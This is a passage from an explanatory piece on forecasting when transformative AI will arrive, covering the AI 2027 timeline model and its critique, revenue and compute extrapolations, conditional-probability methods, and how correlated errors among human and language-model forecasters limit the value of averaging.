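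*Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which explains the FutureSearch forecast, endorses the method and roughly agrees with Lifland and Jurkovic about when AI will saturate RE-Bench. The gap of three years or more between the medians therefore comes mainly from the link from RE-Bench to the target, and better forecasts of RE-Bench scores would do little to narrow that gap. All the forecasters moved their dates later to allow for factors outside the model, giving overall medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033.

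### Criticism of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a blogger and physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model. The AI Futures Project replied later that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Some of the criticism concerned plain errors. One test of a timeline model is to run it backwards and compare the result with what happened. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI had been slowing research a few years earlier. The cause was a bug in how the model raised the speed of AI research, which was supposed to go gradually from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times. Halfway through, the multiplier was 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug made the simpler method's median date nine months later.

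The changes, corrections from another critic (Peter Johnson), and a few small improvements by the authors together moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The shift of more than two years came from correcting errors and revising choices in how the link was built, not from new evidence about AI.

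titotal also argued that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, because the forecasters had replaced the date from the fitted curve with their own estimates. The AI Futures Project basically agreed that the step was unnecessary and dropped it from its next model, but defended adjusting a fitted trend when there is reason to think the trend is wrong. In this case Lifland thought the curve understated the uncertainty. That is a fair defence of the adjustment, but a reader who sees a fitted curve should know that the final forecast does not follow it.

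The main disagreement was over the accelerating trend. titotal showed that several different curves fit the past time horizons about equally well, and the AI Futures Project accepted this. The project's case for acceleration is conceptual. METR defines task length by how long people take, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time would never reach. It also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires less new skill than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

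These arguments make some eventual acceleration plausible, but they do not show that it begins at horizons of hours or days, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. As the table of waiting times shows, the date depends heavily on when the acceleration begins and how strong it is.

titotal concluded that people should not base major decisions on a model without "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation". The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid such decisions, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. Someone choosing whether to start law school, for example, has to assume something about AI timelines, if only by ignoring them. The reply is persuasive as a reason to build models. It does not say how much confidence a particular model deserves, and a model whose median moves by two years after a code review deserves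 a wide margin.

*Comments on AI 2027* discusses another objection to any list of gaps, which is that people are bad at knowing which abilities a job requires, so new gaps appear whenever AI crosses the old ones. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the target, but concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The table allows for this problem in its "anything else" row, which ranges from 3 to almost 15 months. That estimate has the least evidence behind it because it covers gaps nobody has identified.

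The AI Futures Project has since changed its approach, and by mid-2026 Lifland and colleagues were each weighting three ways of anchoring the date.

### A different trend, a different date

The same approach can give a much later date if the analyst extends a different trend. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and used revenue instead.

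Erdil based the threshold on wages for jobs that people can do from home. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and these jobs account for about 46% of wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

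Erdil expected slower growth. The worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. Erdil therefore preferred a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, and gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

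Erdil got a similar date from computing power. If AI needs at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces, a natural threshold is the total for all human brains, which Erdil put at about 10²⁵ operations a second. If chip prices keep falling at the current rate, in 20 years spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times that much. The agreement between the two dates is only mildly reassuring, because Erdil chose both thresholds and the required computing power could easily be ten times higher or lower.

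### Necessary and sufficient components

An analyst can also list the events that the target requires and calculate the probability that all of them happen, or list the events that would each bring the target about and calculate the probability that at least one happens. The result depends on how the events are related.

Suppose each of three components has a 50% chance of happening by 2030:

| By 2030 | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | All move together |
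|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| At least two | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least one | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |

The middle column uses a normal model. Each component has a hidden score and happens if that score is above zero. The score is the sum of a part specific to that component and a part shared by all three, such as the overall level of investment in AI. If both parts come from the same normal distribution, any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. All three components happen when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than each of the three specific parts. Each of these four numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is one in four.

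Correlation between the components makes the target more likely if it requires all three, less likely if any one is enough, and, in this example, makes no difference if any two are enough. An analyst therefore cannot tell which way correlation moves the forecast without specifying how the components lead to the target.

A target that requires every component cannot arrive before the last of them, while a target that requires any one of them arrives with the earliest. Suppose each of three independent components has a 25% chance of happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2033. The chance that all three have happened by 2033 is 42%, and the chance that at least one has happened by 2028 is 58%. The median date is therefore after 2033 for a target that needs all three and before 2028 for a target that needs any one, although each component has a median of 2030.

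Few components are strictly necessary or sufficient for the target. If there is a 25% chance of achieving all three components, and a 60% chance of the target if that happens, this case contributes 15 percentage points to the forecast. If there is also a 10% chance of the target when at least one component is missing, that adds 7.5 points, for a total of 22.5%. Leaving out the case with missing components would cut the forecast by a third.

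### Multiplying many steps

Critics often object that forecasts of this kind can make almost anything look improbable, because they multiply the probabilities of many steps. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and noted that a 50% chance at each would give a total of about 2%. Trump's win does not prove that 2% was wrong, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has identified real errors in this kind of reasoning, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, and they overlook routes that skip a stage.

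The normal model shows how large the first of these mistakes can be. If six components each have a probability of 50%, assuming independence gives a joint probability of 1.6%. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the argument about the smallest number gives one in seven, or 14%, which is about nine times as high.

The reply is that multiplication itself is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account:

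P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

In the correlated example with three components, A has a 50% chance. If A happens, B's chance rises to 67%, and if both happen, C's rises to 75%, so the chance of all three is 25%. With six components, the last has an 86% chance if the other five happen. A long list of steps therefore gives a low answer only if the later steps remain doubtful after the earlier ones have succeeded. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, so forecasters who refuse to multiply risk giving too high an answer.

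A 2023 forecast by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders shows why the dispute is hard to settle. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043, including affordable computing, good robots and the absence of a major war, and got 0.4%. They said each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, so they did not commit the simplest version of the fallacy.

But small errors in the same direction compound. Doubling the odds at every step would raise the result from 0.4% to about 3%. The lowest probability, 16%, was for sufficiently cheap computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objected to this part, according to the project's reply to titotal. Sanders's median for the computing cost of running transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought was far too high. Raising the 16% to 90% would increase the result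 to about 2%.

The charge therefore holds for lists that use unconditional probabilities or leave out alternative routes, but it does not by itself refute a low number. To do that, a critic has to show which conditional probability is too low or describe a route that the list omits. A useful check is for the forecaster to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, and then estimate the last one afresh.

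The opposite mistake is to treat many separate routes to transformative AI as independent, which overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. In the example with three components, assuming independence raises that chance from 75% to 87.5%.

When a forecast adds up gaps, the uncertainty in the total depends on how correlated the gaps are. If two gaps each have a standard deviation of 10 months, their sum has a standard deviation of about 14 months if they are independent, 17 at a correlation of 0.5, and 20 if they are perfectly correlated. Lifland and Jurkovic drew their gaps with a positive correlation because if one ability proves hard to develop, the others probably will too.

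### Conditional questions

If nobody can say what the target requires, forecasters can still say how much each outcome of a component would change their minds. If C₁, C₂ and so on are outcomes of which exactly one will happen, the law of total probability gives

P(T) = P(T | C₁) × P(C₁) + P(T | C₂) × P(C₂) + …

Suppose an analyst divides AI revenue in 2028 into three ranges:

| Revenue in 2028 | Probability | Chance of the target by 2035 if so | Contribution |
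|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 32.5% |

The analyst now has a forecast for the target and a plan for updating it. If revenue turns out to be high, the forecast should rise to 60%.

A conditional probability can reflect correlation as well as causation. High revenue might raise the chance of transformative AI by paying for more research, or it might just be a sign that the systems are more capable than people realised. A forecaster therefore has to consider everything that would probably be true in a world with high revenue, which makes these questions harder than they look. For the same reason, a government cannot use the answers to predict the effect of raising or lowering revenue by law.

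Some conditional questions are worth much more than others. For a yes-or-no component with probability p, the expected improvement in the Brier score from learning the answer is

p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)²,

where q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of the target if the component happens and if it does not. Consider again the two analysts who agreed on a 60% chance that AI would carry out month-long software projects by 2030. One put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 50% if that happened and 10% if not, so learning the answer is worth 0.038. The other gave 15% and 5%, for a value of 0.0024. The same question is 16 times as informative to the first analyst. A component can also matter a great deal if it happens and still make a poor question because it almost certainly won't.

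Forecasters rarely rely on a single component. A *question cluster* is a set of short-term questions that all bear on one broad question too vague or distant to score directly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has promoted this approach. For transformative AI, a cluster might cover revenue, the share of research that AI carries out, and employment in several occupations. As the answers come in, forecasters update their view of the broad question.

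The answers to the component questions provide overlapping evidence, which makes them difficult to combine. Suppose the target starts with a probability of 20%, and each of three questions resolves in a way that is twice as likely if the target is coming as if it is not. If the three answers are independent evidence, the odds double three times and the probability rises to 67%. If all three reflect the same burst of investment, the odds should double only once, which gives 33%.

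*Conditional trees* deal with this by putting the questions in sequence. A forecaster first gives a probability for an early event, then for a later event under each outcome of the first, and so on until every branch ends in a probability for the target. Each probability accounts for the earlier outcomes, so nothing is counted twice. But ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 branches, so a usable tree can include only the few most informative questions.

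In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its researchers produced 75 questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would matter. The interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Informativeness here measures how far forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to do so.

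In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed a less demanding method. The analyst starts with a broad scenario, such as growing tension between the US and China over technology, and asks experts which measurable indicators would point towards it. A crowd forecasts each indicator, and the analyst compares the forecasts with a simple continuation of past trends. The analyst then puts the differences on a common scale, weights them by how closely experts think each indicator is tied to the scenario, and combines them into an index.

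CSET's index measures whether forecasters expect the world to move towards a scenario faster than past trends imply. It doesn't give the probability of the scenario, since nobody has said which index values correspond to which probabilities. Turning the index into a date for transformative AI would require the same kind of threshold that the capability index needs.

### What accurate benchmark forecasts leave open

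The AI Digest survey is the best available test of whether skill at forecasting components carries over to forecasting the target. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Nine in ten respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040.

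The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and a third or more of them did:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench score | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |
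| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the final outcome, and the median from after it was around 10% above.

The survey gave respondents an outdated figure for combined revenue, $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point. It actually grew about 4.8 times. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic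 about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue, the reverse of the usual expectation that people overrate AI's usefulness.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The earlier group's mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group (p = 0.39). Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2.

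Benchmark results cannot settle a dispute between people who forecast the same scores but disagree about what follows from them, as Lifland and Erdil do. Lifland thinks AI good enough at coding would speed up AI research, which would then quickly produce the remaining abilities. Erdil argued that a researcher's real job is much messier than any coding benchmark, so automating it would not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Erdil also thought research would run short of computing power and real-world data if only the supply of researchers grew. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

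Revenue should be a better test, since Erdil's own forecast extrapolates it. The three AI companies' combined revenue was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, about 9.4 doublings short of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold. At the 2025 growth rate, it would reach the threshold around the start of 2030. If it doubled once a year, it would take until 2035. If the growth rate started at its 2025 level and fell by 30% with each doubling, as on Erdil's preferred curve, it would take until about 2054. These dates are rough because the three companies' revenue is not the same as NVIDIA's. Still, they span more than two decades even though they use the same data and threshold. One surprisingly good year makes the early dates more plausible, but it doesn't show when growth will slow.

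More direct evidence would come from measuring components and real-world effects together. For example, researchers could measure how much faster AI research goes as time horizons lengthen, or how many tasks companies hand over to AI as OSWorld scores rise. Lifland and Erdil should expect different results on those questions. Epoch AI also recommends collecting more data on real-world effects, and suggests that respondents forecast them poorly partly because good data is lacking.

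The gap between the two sides has narrowed somewhat. *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion, gives median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs: 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either probability was high enough to require a plan.

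## Correlated errors and how much independent evidence there is

An analyst who forecasts a date for transformative AI will usually find that others have published similar dates. This agreement is reassuring only if the forecasts could have been wrong independently. If six teams extrapolate the same misleading chart, all six dates will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't correct the error.

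### The effective number of forecasts

Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate, with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so

V = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

An average of m independent forecasts of the same accuracy would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasts:

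m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, m is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of forecasts is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind, mainly for normally distributed errors. Other correlations give these effective numbers:

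| Correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 8 years, an analyst who treats ten forecasters as independent will calculate a standard deviation of 2.5 years for their average error. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 5.9 years.

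The gains also shrink quickly. At the same correlation, a second forecast raises the effective number from 1 to 1.33, but a tenth raises it only from 1.80 to 1.82. Adding a less accurate forecaster who uses different sources may therefore help more than adding a good one who uses sources already covered. Suppose an analyst has one forecast with an error variance of 1. Averaging it with an equally good forecast whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first reduces the variance to 0.9. Averaging it with a forecast that has an error variance of 1.5 but unrelated errors reduces it to 0.625.

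Nobody can measure r for dates of transformative AI, because that would take many outcomes, so the analyst has to guess it. The guess matters because ten forecasts are worth 2.7 independent ones if r is 0.3 but only 1.4 if it is 0.7. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports similar sensitivity when an analyst combines whole distributions.

### Bias that every forecaster shares

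The usual calculation of correlation subtracts each forecaster's average error first, so it leaves out any error that is the same on every question. Ten forecasters can therefore have uncorrelated errors, and an effective number of ten, even if each of them expects events five years too late on average. Averaging their forecasts does not reduce that five-year error.

If b is the shared bias, the mean squared error of the average is

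b² + σ²/m.

Adding forecasters can reduce only the second term. With a bias of 5 years, a standard deviation of 8 and a correlation of 0.5, a single forecaster has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 9.4 years. Ten forecasters reduce it to 7.8 and a million to 7.5.

With many past questions, an analyst can distinguish a lasting bias from other shared errors, because the bias recurs on every question while the other errors vary in direction. Transformative AI is a single event, so if everyone's date turns out to be ten years too late, it will make no practical difference whether they shared a lasting bias or all happened to make the same mistaken assumption.

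### How AI forecasts come to share errors

Many AI forecasts rely on the same measurements, especially METR's time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) observes that *AI 2027*, its authors' later updates and other well-known charts often use this one concept and data set. Ho and colleagues converted their capability index into time horizons, and LEAP asks its panellists to forecast them.

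METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates time horizons. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI's success rate as task length increases, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

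An error in the human times would affect every model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move all the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. With the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic used, that would shift the date of reaching any given horizon by five to six months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

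*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AIs and finds a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that use a doubling time measured while AIs were progressing from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks would all overestimate how quickly AIs will progress to longer ones.

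Forecasters also share gaps in the data. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded the contents of METR's page on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, so everyone who relied on the page had the same figures for five months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

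Forecasts can also share errors because they share assumptions about computing power. A forecast based on NVIDIA's revenue and one based on benchmark trends both depend on companies continuing to buy many more chips, so they are less independent than they look. If lenders became unwilling to finance data centres, both forecasts would probably be too early. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecast from early 2026, makes its assumption explicit. It predicts that the rapid growth in horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

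Forecasters also borrow from one another. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers published a timeline model that is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. The Project had used METR's measurements in its 2025 forecast, so similar dates from the two organisations provide much less evidence than two independent estimates would. The same caution applies to agreement among the Project's own methods.

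Discussion has a similar effect, even when it makes people more accurate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants went through four stages of deliberation and had incentives to write persuasive rationales and to forecast accurately. By the end, they had seen many of the same arguments, so an analyst should not treat their forecasts as independent.

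### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now produce hundreds of forecasts, but their errors tend to coincide because developers train the models on much the same public text. Averaging many of these forecasts therefore reduces error less than averaging the same number of independent ones would.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of different models are correlated. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, so the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Some of the questions had resolved before the models were trained. Excluding those whose answers were probably in the models' training data gave a mean correlation of 0.78.

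All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Their average forecast therefore has a bias of about 11 points, which the correlation does not measure.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. Suppose an event depends on a coin flip, and two forecasters independently say 45% or 55% at random. Their errors have a correlation of 0.99 even though they share no mistake, because nearly all of each error comes from the coin. The 1.2 is still a fair guide to how little averaging can gain. Spiro's comparison with human crowds is much less reliable, because the typical human error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from earlier research and not from the same questions.

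These models are old, but newer and better ones seem to have the same problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest standard models make tightly correlated predictions, although Grok 4 and a specially trained model are somewhat less correlated with the rest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, on ordinary test questions, more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. An analyst who selects only the best models may therefore get less variety than expected.

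Voting among models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of them.

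Adding more systems can also make a combined forecast worse, because some systems forecast poorly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between AI systems and ten professional forecasters, where a score of zero means a tie. A team of the ten best AI systems scored −0.26, almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Language-model crowds can still do well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and others in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a considerable difference. Giving the models different evidence may help more than adding models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites research in which different evidence prevented herding,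 and recommends that studies report how much the models' evidence overlaps.

People who consult these models might absorb their errors too. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no significant effect remained after Spiro accounted for the forecasts' general movement towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it does not rule out such an effect.

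### The record of AI forecasts since 2022

The XPT had 169 participants. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse the numbers. These are totals for the whole tournament, not for each question. The participants' forecasts included scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

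By the time Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The two groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
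| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. Across all the resolved questions, though, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts working in their own field. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

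In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year, and told them that the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

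The close agreement between the three groups is weak evidence, because they all started from the same 1.5-hour horizon. They expected between 1 and 1.2 doublings in just over eight months. A doubling time of 4.5 months would have given about 5.5 hours by the end of the year. METR's figure is also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Metavert lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, with a 95% interval from 27 to 170 minutes. The forecasts were probably too low, but a gap of 20 minutes in either direction is too small to tell us much.

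Of the groups whose forecasts Todd scored, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what these leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd's forecasts were among the faster ones on LEAP, but they were often too slow as well. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an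 AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Some forecasts erred the other way or were about right. Todd's median for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, even though the largest AI company's revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

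### How many separate tests the record contains

These results provide far fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. The questions Todd scored include LEAP's questions about time horizons, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and Todd is also a LEAP panellist. The Olympiad result in the XPT falls within the period Todd examined and depends on the same advances in mathematical reasoning as the FrontierMath scores.

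The four XPT results favour the experts over the superforecasters much more strongly if the results are independent than if they share a cause. If they are independent, the probability of all four is the product of the individual probabilities, which is about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. This favours the experts by a factor of 65. But if a single cause, such as unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, produced all four, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest individual probability. That is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a factor of less than four.

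A long run of underestimates can mislead in the same way. Suppose forecasters have no bias, so each outcome has a 50% chance of exceeding their median forecast. The chance that ten outcomes in a row exceed it is 1 in 1,024 if the questions are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 in the normal model from the previous section, the chance is 1 in 11.

There have been perhaps two main episodes since 2022, the rapid improvement of language models after the XPT and the arrival of reasoning models from September 2024. Revenue is partly separate evidence, since customers could have been slow to pay for better models, but it also depends on how good the models are.

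### Remedies and their costs

It is better to average forecasts by dataset first. If four forecasts based on one dataset all give 2028, and two based on another both give 2040, averaging all six gives (4 × 2028 + 2 × 2040)/6 = 2032. Averaging within each dataset and then across the two gives (2028 + 2040)/2 = 2034.

The first answer is right if all six forecasts have independent errors, and the second if forecasts from the same dataset share their errors completely. For cases in between, the analyst can weight each group's average by the inverse of its error variance. If the correlation is 0.5 within each group and zero between them, the average of the four forecasts has an error variance of 0.625σ² and the average of the two has 0.75σ². The first group then gets 55% of the weight, and the combined average falls in the middle of 2033. Even at this moderate correlation, the result is closer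 to the grouped average than to the simple one.

These dates come from two conflicting bodies of evidence, so a linear pool of the two groups' distributions describes the disagreement better than a narrow curve around 2034 does.

Epidemic forecasts show why it can help to group models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds that models predicting COVID-19 cases in the United States fell into a few families. Correlations were often above 0.95 within a family but much weaker, or even negative, between families. Combining 28 models improved accuracy by 34%. If each model alone had been unbiased and no better than the reference forecast, the 28 would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent models (1/0.66² ≈ 2.3).

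A drawback of grouping forecasts by source is that someone has to decide what counts as a source, and that choice can determine the answer. An analyst who wants a later date could merge two groups of early forecasts and split a group of late ones. Grouping also gives one eccentric forecaster as much weight as four careful teams combined if those teams use the same data. The analyst should therefore choose the groups before looking at the dates, and still screen out poor forecasts.

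**Simulate a common factor.** *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an equation for the normal model of the previous section, originally meant for the errors of language models:

Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j.

Here Z_j is the hidden score of component j, U is the shared part, such as the pace of AI progress, and ξ_j is the part specific to that component. U and each ξ_j have variance 1, and any two scores have correlation ρ. For each of thousands of simulated futures, the analyst draws one value of U, calculates every component, and then calculates the target.

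If ten milestones each have a 50% chance and are independent, there is an 89% chance that between three and seven of them will happen. With ρ at 0.5, every number from zero to ten is equally likely, so that chance falls to 45%. The average number is five in both cases.

This method requires the analyst to choose ρ, and the result may look more precise than that choice justifies. A single normal factor also tends to understate how often many components take extreme values together, as they might if war cut off the supply of chips. Running the simulation with several values of ρ at least shows how much the result depends on it.

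The analyst can present results by scenario, with separate forecasts for a future in which investment stalls, one in which current trends continue, and one in which AI research speeds up sharply. Forecasts within a scenario share an assumption about the pace of AI progress, so their remaining errors are closer to independent and averaging them works better. Readers can also see which assumption the result depends on. But combining the scenarios into a single probability requires estimating how likely each one is, and forecasters may share errors in those estimates. Readers may also remember the most vivid scenario and forget how unlikely it was.

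An analyst should remove one whole source at a time, along with every forecast that depends on it, and report the range of results. In the example with six forecasts, removing any single forecast changes the simple average of 2032 by less than two years, which makes the average look stable. But removing the first dataset and the four forecasts that depend on it changes the average to 2040, and removing the second changes it to 2028.

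This test takes little work, but it can find only the dependencies the analyst has thought of. If both datasets rely on the assumption that spending on computing will keep rising, dropping either one will not show how much the answer depends on that assumption. The test also cannot show which source is right, and removing the best source may make the forecast look more uncertain than it is.

### Whether to correct for past underestimation

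If forecasters have repeatedly expected too little progress, the case for raising their next forecasts is strongest where the cause of the error is known and still applies. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. Such scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

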